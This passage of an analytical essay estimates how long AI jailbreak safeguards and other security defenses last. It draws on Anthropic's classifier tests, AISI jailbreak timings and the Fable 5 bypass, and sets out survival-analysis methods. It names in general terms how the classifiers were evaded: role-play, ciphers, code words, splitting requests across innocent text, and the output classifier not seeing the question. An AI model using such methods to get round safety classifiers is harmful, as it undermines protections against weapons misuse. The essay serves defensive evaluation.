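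The researchers also replayed a sample of the prompts from the bounty program. Of these, 0.5% succeeded against the prototype, and fewer succeeded against a new version built with the improved methods but covering the same weapons. Sharma and colleagues caution that this comparison may favor the new version because the participants had aimed their prompts at the prototype. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be novelty advantage.

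### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons. Participants had to get past eight levels, each with one harmful question. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first level, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who failed it.

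Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a two-person team, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

The five days depended partly on the prizes, which Anthropic didn't offer until February 5. One skilled attacker would also need fewer than 3,700 hours, because people who failed spent most of that time. The team that found the universal jailbreak had at most a week to find it.

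The prototype may not be stronger than the demo version. Chance could easily explain why nobody found a universal jailbreak for it, despite spending more hours trying. If people found universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The participants, questions and grading also differed.

Anthropic points out two ways the demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so an approach that worked early on kept working. Outside a test, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers in response.

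The winners mostly used familiar techniques, such as role-play, ciphers and harmless code words, but they had to find versions that would get past both classifiers.

### The 2026 successor

Further tests showed that such disguises worked because the output classifier read Claude's answer without the question. It could miss coded terms that made sense only to someone who had read the request. Attackers could also get past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

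The disguises also made the model's answers less accurate, which made the attacks less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Under two of the attacks, it got 49% and 32%. The gap between those two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

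The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. The researchers cut the cost by having a small classifier check all traffic and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The final, production-grade system replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activity while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide on those conversations. The two tend to make different mistakes, so a disguise that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

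Paid attackers tested all four systems. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, and as universal if it got the system to answer all eight.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries by attackers | High-risk jailbreaks per million queries | Universal jailbreaks | Running cost |
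|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8% |
| Production-grade system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the production-grade system were no stronger than the original pair of classifiers, a result at least this favorable to it would still occur about 15% of the time. The pooled evidence for the newer systems is stronger. Together they had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the original pair, and chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time. But the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, and those changes may account for some of the difference.

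Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system without finding a universal jailbreak. People spent more than twice as long on the 2025 demo and found one or two, so even a system no stronger than the demo would probably have survived the shorter test.

Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The program's result was therefore a poor guide to what better-equipped attackers could do.

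The clearest progress was in refusals. In December 2025, the researchers ran the production-grade system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. The prototype had refused nearly 900 times as many. A filter that refuses very few requests can block fewer that merely look odd, so the new system's resistance to attack is notable.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different companies.

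The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It attributes the longer times to safeguards that several companies added, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to faster fixes for jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In results from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attacks.

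Protection also varied widely among systems released at about the same time. Some could be broken with simple jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, said that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse requests, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times as easy to break as those that companies kept on their own servers.

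According to The Decoder, the institute needed six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the model introduced that April in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. The earlier seven-hour test used a different model and biology requests, so the similar times don't show whether safeguards had improved or declined.

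### Harder to break, or just new

The expert took ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak on the earlier system, but seven hours on the later one, where they had to invent a new jailbreak. Some of the extra time therefore went into inventing the jailbreak, which attackers need to do only once.

Suppose six and a half of the seven hours went into inventing the jailbreak and half an hour into using it on the test questions. Anyone who obtained the method could then break the same system in half an hour, unless the company had fixed the weakness. The defense would then take three times as long to break as the earlier one, down from 40 times. If the method took two hours to apply even with full instructions, the defense would keep much more of its advantage.

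Two further measurements could separate these effects: how long a second expert needs to use the new jailbreak on the later system, and how long an expert would need to invent a jailbreak for the earlier system without using public ones. The institute has published neither, so readers can't tell from its figures how much of the increase is novelty advantage. Experts should also get faster as they break more systems. If they did, the times understate how much harder the later system was to break.

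The gap in Davies's figures between five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones must come mostly from something specific to biology, probably the additional filters that companies have built for it. If experts had been slow because the model itself was unfamiliar, the other requests should have taken hours too. The figures don't settle whether those filters are intrinsically hard to get past or only unfamiliar.

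Anthropic's tests come closer to an answer because the attackers had to work out a new approach each time. Universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours on the original pair of classifiers. The only one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours, so the apparent increase in difficulty rests on a single jailbreak. High-risk jailbreaks, which include less complete ones, took an average of 33 hours on the two-stage system, and the only one on the production-grade system took 30. These times are the attackers' own estimates and exclude everybody who tried and failed.

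The change in design is the best evidence that the defense itself became harder to break. An exchange classifier can check an odd answer against the question, which the old output classifier could not do regardless of its training. This reduced a known weakness, even if attackers have since found others.

### Patches, bans and the useful life of a jailbreak

A jailbreak's value to an attacker depends on how long it keeps working. If someone spends 30 hours developing one and it works for a year, each day of use required about five minutes of work. If the company blocks it after three days, each day of use required ten hours. The filter is equally hard to break in both cases, but in the second the attacker has to keep developing new jailbreaks.

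Companies can shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working by paying for reports of jailbreaks, watching for methods that spread online, and retraining the classifiers on new examples. The UK AI Security Institute also mentions detecting and banning malicious users. Bans mainly hurt attackers who are still searching for a jailbreak, because failed attempts set off the filters. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak may never be flagged. The automated search that broke the academic filters made up to 800 attempts per scenario. If a company closed an account after 20 flagged messages, and nearly every attempt was flagged, an 800-attempt search would use up about 40 accounts.

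A company can only patch a jailbreak it knows about, so jailbreaks that people report or post may last only days, while those that attackers keep secret last much longer.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers against cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The jailbreak was usable on the public service for at most three days because Anthropic withdrew the model, not because it fixed the weakness.

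During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that access returned the next day. The 99% figure covers only the reported method, a static attack. The new classifier also made the system flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. A company that patched every jailbreak this way could return to nearly the refusal rates that made the first prototype unusable.

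The seriousness of the original jailbreak is debatable. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic calls the jailbreak minor because it unlocked only requests within the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked by the classifiers as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although the government did restore access. A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed a separate bypass, but Anthropic disputes that the posted examples got past its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

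After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores jailbreaks on how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks they work on, how much skill and how many retries they take to use, and how easily others can obtain them. The last score can go from low to high overnight if somebody posts a jailbreak that only one specialist knew. Anthropic also opened a new bounty program for Fable 5 and announced a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

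The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Without a retest, outsiders can't tell whether a patch fixed a weakness or only blocked the example that testers submitted.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after its return and found no universal jailbreak for it or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, with results published on July 29, 2026. Both models withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, so $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of a jailbreak, and a better-funded attacker might still succeed. The same tests broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. An attacker who doesn't care which model supplies the answer can use whichever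 is cheapest to jailbreak.

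## What made some advantages last days and others years

Anthropic's jailbreak filters lasted five days in a public test, while Macs went about a decade before criminals infected large numbers of them. The table compares the seven cases, with new software and new hardware in separate rows.

| Case | What the protection rested on | Time to first known break | Attackers' effort | What ended it | What remained |
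|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New software versions, 1999–2008 | Unfamiliar code, perhaps few users | 110 days (median) | Unknown | A published flaw, usually one that older versions shared | Little: later flaws came faster |
| Apple's memory tagging | Hardware checks on memory use | About 8 months | Under a week after finding the flaws; search time unknown | Two flaws used together | Still blocks many kinds of flaw |
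| Macs | Few victims, no ready-made tools | About a decade | Unknown | A Java flaw, later rented password stealers | Unknown |
| Greylisting | Spam programs that never retry | About 4 years | Unknown, probably small | Some spam programs added retries | Stopped 37% of spam in 2021 |
| Cylance's malware detector | Old disguises did not fool a learned model | About 4 years | Unknown | Text copied from a video game | Unknown since the fix |
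| Defensive distillation | Scores that misled the existing attack | 8 months | Unknown | A corrected version of that attack | None |
| Diffusion language models | Jailbreaks built for left-to-right models | 5 months | Unknown | Attacks made for the new design | Little |
| Anthropic's filters, public test | Classifiers for weapons content | 6 days | 3,700 hours by all participants | Familiar disguises, refined | Most participants still failed |

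These times aren't strictly comparable, because the software row measures the time until someone publishes a flaw in a version, while the Mac row measures the time until the first mass infection. Mac OS X was also in the software study, so by the software row's measure its protection lasted months rather than a decade.

The two figures for effort can't be compared directly either. The 3,700 hours spent on Anthropic's filters include the time of everyone who failed, which makes the filters look much harder to break than Apple's memory tagging, on which Calif's researchers spent at most about 210 hours once they had the flaws. Successful attackers in a later test needed an average of only 27 hours per universal jailbreak.

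The calendar times also include the wait before anybody capable started work, and in most of these cases nobody recorded when the attackers began.

People usually explain these differences by what attackers stand to gain, how hard it is for them to adapt, how well their old tools still work, how much feedback they get, or how fast defenders respond. Seven cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, but they show that no single factor explains all the differences.

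### What attackers stand to gain

Macs are the best evidence that the payoff to attackers matters. In 2003 they made up less than 1.5% of the world's desktop computers and less than 3.5% of its laptops, according to Scientific American, and by 2012 they made up about 7% of the whole market. Attackers had many more potential victims by then, and nothing suggests that Macs had become easier to break into.

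Defensive distillation doesn't fit the explanation that defenses fail sooner when attackers have more to gain from breaking them. It lasted only eight months, even though nobody could make money by fooling a program that reads handwritten digits. Researchers can publish a paper when they break a defense. But if we count publications, prizes and curiosity as payoffs, we can find a payoff behind any break, and we can no longer use the explanation to predict how long a defense will last.

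A better test would change the reward while keeping the defense the same. Anthropic nearly did this when it added prizes partway through its public test, but by the time anyone passed all eight levels, people had also had several days of practice.

### The cost of adapting

Mac malware also supports the idea that attackers adapt when doing so takes little effort. Few criminals attacked Macs when they had to write their own tools, but many more did once they could rent a password stealer. When Apple began warning users about commands pasted into Terminal, a campaign using another built-in program appeared within about two weeks.

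Greylisting is the clearest counterexample. In June 2003, Harris invited an anti-spam mailing list to "try to poke holes in it", as quoted in *New proposal for spam blocking* (2003). That October, jmason.ie explained that a spam program could beat greylisting just by remembering the addresses, the relay computer it had used, and the number it had used to generate random text in the message. The relay would usually still be available an hour later, because attempts to shut down such machines almost never succeeded.

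Spammers could also have copied the retries from free mail software such as Sendmail, which by default tries again every ten minutes and keeps a message for five days, according to Pagani and colleagues. More than three years passed between the jmason.ie post and the May 2007 report that a few spammers had started resending messages, and most of the big spam programs still didn't retry in 2014. A defense that is very easy to break can therefore last for years if attackers earn enough without breaking it.

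The Cylance bypass was easy to use once Skylight had published it. CERT/CC warned that even unsophisticated attackers could add the text without rewriting their malware. This ease of use does little to explain why the bypass took four years to appear, because somebody first had to work out which text would fool the model.

### How well old tools still work

Attackers can move faster when they already have tools that work on the new target. Automated attack kits for Windows already exploited the flaw that Flashback used on Macs, according to Krebs on Security (2012), so the criminals did not have to discover it. Similarly, jailbreaks that depended on the model writing from left to right mostly failed on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, while ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a larger task, worked without changes.

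Software releases are harder to explain this way. Clark and colleagues reported that 83% of the first flaws found in open-source versions also affected older versions, compared with 59% for closed-source ones. Attackers can also read open-source code. Yet open-source versions had longer honeymoons, the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge of old code mattered most. Their faster release schedule may explain this, but the figures still don't support the idea that knowledge of old code shortens the honeymoon.

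### Honeymoons outside software

Attackers also gain tools from the first successful attack. Clark, Blaze and Smith looked for this pattern in protocols and cryptography in *Blood in the Water*. One of their examples is the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol from 1978, which lets two computers confirm each other's identity over a network. In 1994 a researcher published a classification of attacks on such protocols. An attack that fitted the classification followed in 1995, then four new attacks in 1996 and four more in 1997.

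The payoff can't easily explain that long wait, because the protocol was public and the academics attacking it had a strong incentive to publish throughout. Shared knowledge of how to attack such protocols better explains the sudden burst, since researchers learned from the classification what to look for.

Cryptographic hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file, followed a similar course. For years researchers published no serious attack on MD5, and then they published several increasingly damaging ones. One paper that Clark and colleagues cite describes how to break both MD5 and other hash functions, so techniques evidently carried over from one design to the next.

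This evidence is thin. *Blood in the Water* describes itself as a "cursory initial analysis", and it mostly counts published attacks by year. Those counts also rise when a subject becomes fashionable or the field grows, even if attacks haven't become easier. Its remaining example, virtual machines, is hardly a non-software case, because a virtual machine is a program that imitates a computer.

The paper points out that a protocol, unlike ordinary software, usually has a single job, so designers either fix it after an attack or abandon it. They don't keep adding new features for attackers to study, which may be why the attacks came in a short burst.

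### How much feedback attackers get

An attacker who can see how close each attempt came to succeeding should learn faster than one who can't. The Cylance bypass fits this well, because Skylight's researchers could see the product's scores and, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, had bought a copy of it.

Feedback on whether an attack worked helps attackers adapt faster once they have started, but it doesn't give them a reason to start. Cylance had been selling its antivirus product for years before anyone published a bypass. Greylisting is a clearer example, because most spammers didn't adapt even though they got an immediate error for every refused message.

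*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) compares attackers with different amounts of feedback. Internet censors can use classifiers that sort encrypted connections by the size, direction and timing of their first packets, the small units in which data travels. The paper's tool, also called NetGuise, disguises blocked traffic as that of a permitted application. It can enlarge or delay packets, but it can't shrink them or send them early.

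In one test, each tool had to disguise traffic packet by packet without knowing what would come next. An older tool called Amoeba could query the classifier after every packet, while NetGuise could not query it at all. NetGuise still passed as the chosen application 33% of the time on average, compared with 14% for Amoeba. Wu and colleagues had to modify Amoeba for the test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. NetGuise had also been trained on similar classifiers. An attacker who can build or buy a good stand-in for a defense may therefore need little feedback from the real one, so hiding a defense's scores from users protects it less than it seems to.

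### How fast defenders respond

Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when both sides keep adapting. In each round, they trained a new classifier on the disguised traffic from the previous round, then retrained each evasion tool against it and measured how often the tool succeeded. The classifier is the defense here, though many people would side with those evading it.

| Evasion tool | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
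|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| PANTS-BB | 61.5% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Amoeba | 60.1% | 28.5% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| BAP | 18.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The evader adapted last before each measurement, yet its success fell every time, so the side that adapts last does not always win. Over the four rounds, the older tools lost about three quarters of their success, while NetGuise lost a little under half.

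The classifier's gains also shrank. It cut NetGuise's success rate by 19.6 points in the first round, then by 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3, each a little more than half the previous cut. If that pattern continued, the success rate would level off at around 39%, so retraining alone would never stop NetGuise.

These results probably overstate how well the defender would do. The researchers gave the classifier correctly labeled examples of disguised traffic, which a real censor would struggle to get. On the other hand, they let the evasion tools see all 30 packets before changing any of them, which isn't possible on a live connection.

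A simple design change reduced NetGuise's success as much as all four rounds of retraining did. When the classifier used 50 packets instead of 30, NetGuise's success fell from 82.4% to 43.6%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic. But NetGuise still disguised only the first 30 packets in that test. Because the attack had not been adapted to the new design, some of the improvement may be novelty advantage.

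Apple's handling of Java shows that slow fixes don't always attract attackers. Krebs on Security found in 2009 that Apple took about six months on average to fix Java flaws after the official fix came out, yet Macs had no mass infection at that time. In 2012 Apple was faster, issuing its fix on April 2, 45 days after Oracle's on February 17, but attackers had become more interested in Macs, and Flashback spread.

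A fast response more often limits the damage from an attack than prevents it, because the defender usually has to learn of the attack first. The fix also has to reach users. BlackBerry Cylance promised that customers running current versions would get its 2019 fix automatically, but anyone who had relied on its earlier promise of protection without updates might not have received it. Routine updates don't necessarily help. Cylance retrained its models about every six months, according to the AI Incident Database, but a new model can have the same bias as the old one if developers train it the same way.

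### Breaks and survivals that nobody recorded

All of these cases are on record because somebody attacked the defense and published the result, or studied it closely. Defenses that nobody attacked are almost never recorded. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes the Cylance bypass but can't include a detector that nobody tried to fool, because it only records incidents.

Suppose companies release 100 defenses in the same year. Attackers work seriously on 20 of them and break 15, typically after six months. Someone who reads the published breaks would conclude that such defenses last about six months. Yet 85% of all the defenses survived, as did 25% of those that faced a serious attack. We can't tell from these figures how the other 80 would have done under serious attack. Attackers don't choose their targets at random, and they may have picked the 20 that looked easiest or most valuable.

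The software study has this problem too. Clark and colleagues started from lists of the most popular programs and left out any that were missing from the vulnerability databases, which excluded every program with no reported flaws. The 110-day median describes popular software that people were already examining, and obscure programs may well go much longer without a reported flaw.

Successful attacks can also be missing from the record. According to *Blood in the Water*, the US National Security Agency found a weakness in the hash function SHA-0 after its release, and academic researchers took at least two years to find it. During that time, SHA-0 looked unbroken to everyone outside the agency.

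Mac malware was hard to see because few Mac owners ran security software that could report an attack. This was partly why a Symantec researcher who presented data from millions of Windows computers in 2012 had little to say about Macs. Two people told the editor of ;login: that an underground market in Mac malware already existed, but neither would say so on the record. Their claim contradicts F-Secure's statement that year that there was no real market. If the two were right, Macs seemed safe before 2012 partly because few people were looking for attacks.

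## How to estimate the half-life

Many breaks and survivals go unrecorded, so the owner of a new defense usually has to start by testing that defense alone. Suppose a red team spends 3,000 hours attacking a filter without getting past it. The filter may still be breakable, but it can't be very easy to break, and the owner can use simple arithmetic to calculate a minimum half-life from that result.

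### A test with no breaks

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate is constant, so every hour of effort has the same chance of breaking a defense that is still standing. If that rate is λ per hour, the chance that the defense survives *E* hours is

*S*(*E*) = e^(−λ*E*).

If the hazard rate is a constant λ per hour, the probability that a defense still works falls to one half after ln 2/λ hours, or about 0.693/λ. With a hazard rate of 0.001 per hour, the half-life is about 693 hours.

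A test without a break rules out high hazard rates. If λ were 0.01 per hour, the filter would almost certainly have been broken within 3,000 hours. By convention, we rule out any rate that would have given the filter less than a 5% chance of surviving the test. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate not ruled out after *n* hours is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 hours that is 0.001 per hour, so the half-life is at least 693 hours with 95% confidence.

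When attackers fail to break a defense, the minimum half-life is about 23% of the hours tested. For example, attackers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production-grade filters without finding a universal jailbreak, which implies a half-life of at least 400 hours.

The true half-life may be much longer than the 693-hour minimum. A filter with a half-life of 3,000 hours would have had an even chance of getting through the 3,000-hour test without a break. But a single break during the test would have lowered the minimum to 438 hours.

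If the public then spends 100 equally skilled hours a day attacking the filter, it will reach 693 hours in about a week. At one hour a day, reaching that total would take almost two years.

The requirement that attackers be equally skilled is hard to meet. If only 300 of the red team's 3,000 hours came from people good enough to break the filter, the minimum half-life is 69 hours of work by people that skilled. Counting hours is also harder than it sounds. In 1995, Littlewood and colleagues described two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward.

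Engineers who certify safety-critical software face the same problem with failure-free hours. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, these hours count only if the software never changes, the operating conditions match the intended use, and the testers detect every failure. A developer who updates a filter every month therefore can't simply add up its hours across versions. If the red team's grading program detects only half of the successful attacks, the hazard rate could be twice as high as the test suggests, and the minimum half-life drops to 347 hours.

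### When attackers learn

A constant hazard rate means the thousandth hour of work is no more likely to succeed than the first. But attackers learn how a defense behaves, build tools and read each other's results, so the rate may well rise.

The Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, allows for this with one extra number, the shape *k*:

*S*(*E*) = e^(−(*E*/*s*)^*k*),

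where *s* sets the scale in hours. A shape of 1 gives the constant rate again. With a shape of 2, the hazard rate rises in proportion to the effort so far, so it is twice as high after 2,000 hours as after 1,000.

Take the same test, with 3,000 hours and no break. The 5% cutoff now requires (3,000/*s*)² = 3, so *s* is at least 1,732 hours. The remaining half-life is the extra effort *x* that halves the chance of survival from here, which means

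((3,000 + *x*)/1,732)² = 3 + 0.693.

Solving this gives *x* = 329 hours, less than half of the 693 hours under a constant rate. Other shapes give:

| Shape | Hazard rate | Minimum remaining half-life after 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 1,546 hours |
| 1 | Constant | 693 hours |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to effort | 329 hours |
| 3 | Rises faster | 215 hours |

The rate could also fall, for instance if attackers try their best ideas first and then run out.

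A test with no breaks can't show which row is right, because all of them are compatible with that result. The evidence has to come from other defenses. In the software study, people found flaws about one and a half times as fast after the first one as before it, which suggests that the rate rises, but not steeply. The rate may also jump instead of following a smooth curve. If somebody publishes a tool that makes each hour ten times as productive, the hazard rate immediately rises tenfold, and a half-life of 693 hours falls to 69.

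### Growing effort and cheaper AI labor

The number of hours people spend each day may also grow. Suppose attackers start at *r* hours a day and their effort doubles every *d* days. The time they take to put in *E* hours is

*t* = *d* × log₂(1 + *E* ln 2/(*rd*)).

If attackers start at one hour a day and double their daily hours every 120 days, they use up the 693 hours in about 279 days. At a steady hour a day, they would take 693 days. By day 279 they are putting in five hours a day, so the next 693 hours take only 102 days.

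Cheaper AI labor could produce this kind of growth without any new attackers. Attackers' effort equals their budget divided by the price of an hour of work. If they keep spending the same amount and the price of equally good work halves every 120 days, their effort doubles every 120 days. They may also spend more, since attacks that used to lose money would become profitable. If every halving of the price led them to spend 50% more, their effort would triple every 120 days, and they would use up the 693 hours in 218 days.

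An AI agent and an expert get different amounts done in an hour. The agent that tried to build an exploit from Calif's published Mac flaws worked for 43 hours without getting full control. One way to convert agent hours to expert hours would be to have both attack the same defenses, known to be breakable, and compare how many hours each needs. If agents need 20 hours for every hour an expert needs but cost a hundredth as much per hour, a dollar spent on agents buys five times as much attack work as a dollar spent on experts.

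Agents may also duplicate each other's work. A hundred copies of one model are likely to try many of the same approaches, so 100 agent-hours in parallel could accomplish far less than 100 hours from people with different backgrounds. A developer who runs agents for 3,000 hours and finds nothing shouldn't claim a half-life of 693 hours if the agents spent most of that time repeating each other's work.

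Developers can buy the cheaper labor too. If the price falls tenfold, the developer can afford 30,000 hours of testing instead of 3,000, and a clean result would raise the minimum half-life to 6,930 hours. If attackers also put in ten times as many hours a day, the filter would last as long in calendar time as before. Defenses are in danger if their developers tested them only at the old price.

### Survival curves from past defenses

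We can estimate the half-life from records of several similar defenses without choosing a formula for the hazard rate. The defenses nobody has broken are difficult to account for. Leaving them out makes defenses look weaker than they are, and so does counting each as broken on the day its test ended.

The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Each defense counts for as long as attackers worked on it, then drops out of the calculation. Suppose attackers broke three filters after 100, 300 and 600 hours, and gave up on three others after 200, 400 and 800 hours.

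| Effort | Filters still under attack | Share that survive this break | Share surviving overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 300 hours | 4 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 600 hours | 2 | 1/2 | 31% |

The overall share falls below one half at 600 hours, so that is the estimated survival half-life. The median for the three broken filters alone is 300 hours.

A simpler way to use the same data is to assume a constant hazard rate and estimate it by dividing the number of breaks by the total effort. Three breaks in 2,400 hours give a rate of 1 per 800 hours and a half-life of 555 hours. With so few breaks, this estimate is very rough, and the data are consistent with any half-life from about 190 to 2,700 hours.

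Both calculations assume that attackers stopped for reasons unrelated to how close they were to success. The estimate is too low if they gave up on the 800-hour filter because breaking it was hopeless, and too high if a company ended a test because the red team was about to get through.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies these methods to language models, counting how many rounds of conversation a model stays consistent while a user keeps challenging it. In the quarter of conversations where the text had drifted the most, the median survival was about four rounds. In the low-risk group, it was about eight, but the conversations ended there, so the true figure may be higher. The groups are based on drift during the conversations, which makes the difference between them less useful for predicting how a new conversation will go. Converting a half-life in rounds to hours or days also requires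 knowing how quickly attackers hold conversations.

### RAND's exploit lifetimes

The best real survival curve in computer security comes from the research organization RAND. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. The group that owned the exploits, called BUSBY in the report, had kept most of them secret.

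Ablon and Bogart measured an exploit's life from when BUSBY found the flaw until somebody else made it public. They had usable dates for 127 exploits, about half of which were still alive. The Kaplan–Meier curve gave a median life of 5.07 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter died within 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted longer than 9.53.

The average life is harder to calculate, because it depends on how long the surviving exploits will last. Ablon and Bogart therefore fitted a constant hazard rate and got an average of 6.9 years. At that rate, a quarter of exploits would die within 2.0 years, half within 4.8, and three quarters within 9.6. The observed figures are close to these, except that somewhat more exploits died young.

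The curve measures how long exploits lasted, not how long defenses did, because BUSBY had already broken the software at the start of each period. For half of the exploits, everyone else took more than five years to find out, so even five years without a published break is weak evidence that nobody has one.

The five-year median also overstates how long an exploit stays useful. Exploit developers told RAND that most of their exploits die because the vendor rewrites the code, usually without noticing the flaw. Ablon and Bogart left BUSBY's 21 exploits of this kind out of the survival curve. They also left out seven that BUSBY had bought from outsiders, because nobody had recorded when the flaws were found. All seven were dead, and bought exploits that died had lasted less than a year and a half on average, so including them would have lowered the median. But they also excluded 13 exploits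 for abandoned products, and including those would have raised the median because the flaws will never be fixed.

Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share of BUSBY's flaws that outsiders rediscovered, which depended almost entirely on the time window. It was about 40% over the full 14 years, 5.8% in a typical year and 0.9% in a typical 90-day period. People could therefore cite the same data as evidence that rediscovery is common or that it is rare. An average life of 6.9 years implies an annual rate of 13.5%, more than twice the 5.8% they found. The 5.8% is lower at least partly because it includes exploits whose status was uncertain or whose code had changed.

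### Choosing the comparison group

A survival curve is useful only if the new defense resembles the old ones. A new filter against prompt injection could be compared with the academic defenses that Nasr and colleagues retested, all of which attackers got past. It could also be compared with the filters that companies run on their own servers, some of which took experts many hours to get past. The two groups would give very different half-lives.

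Narrow groups contain few breaks, so the narrowest group that fits may give an imprecise estimate. Ablon and Bogart split their exploits by platform and found an average life of 8.6 years for Linux (confidence interval 5.3 to 14.1) and 6.4 years for Windows (4.3 to 9.4), a difference that could easily be chance. For one small group of miscellaneous exploits, the estimate was 21.5 years, with an interval from 5 to 59. None of the characteristics they tried clearly predicted a long or short life, though some might have with more data.

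Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even with a large sample of old products, the new one may differ in some important way that nobody has seen before. There is also no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

A good track record proves little. If we start with no idea how often a development method succeeds, and it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a company's last five filters all survived their first year, the next one would have a 6/7, or 86%, chance of doing the same. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that attackers are no more interested in the sixth filter than they were in the first five.

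### As long again

People without a comparison group sometimes use a simpler rule and assume that something will probably last about as long as it already has. This is one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have already lasted longer to have more time left. The physicist Richard Gott used similar reasoning in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

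Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains where the rule comes from. Suppose a defense has a constant hazard rate, but we don't know what it is and consider every value from zero up to some maximum equally likely. The longer the defense survives, the less plausible the high rates become. After it has survived for a long time *t*₀, the chance that it lasts a further *t* is close to

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*),

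which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. The defense itself hasn't become any stronger. We have only learned that it was probably one of the stronger ones.

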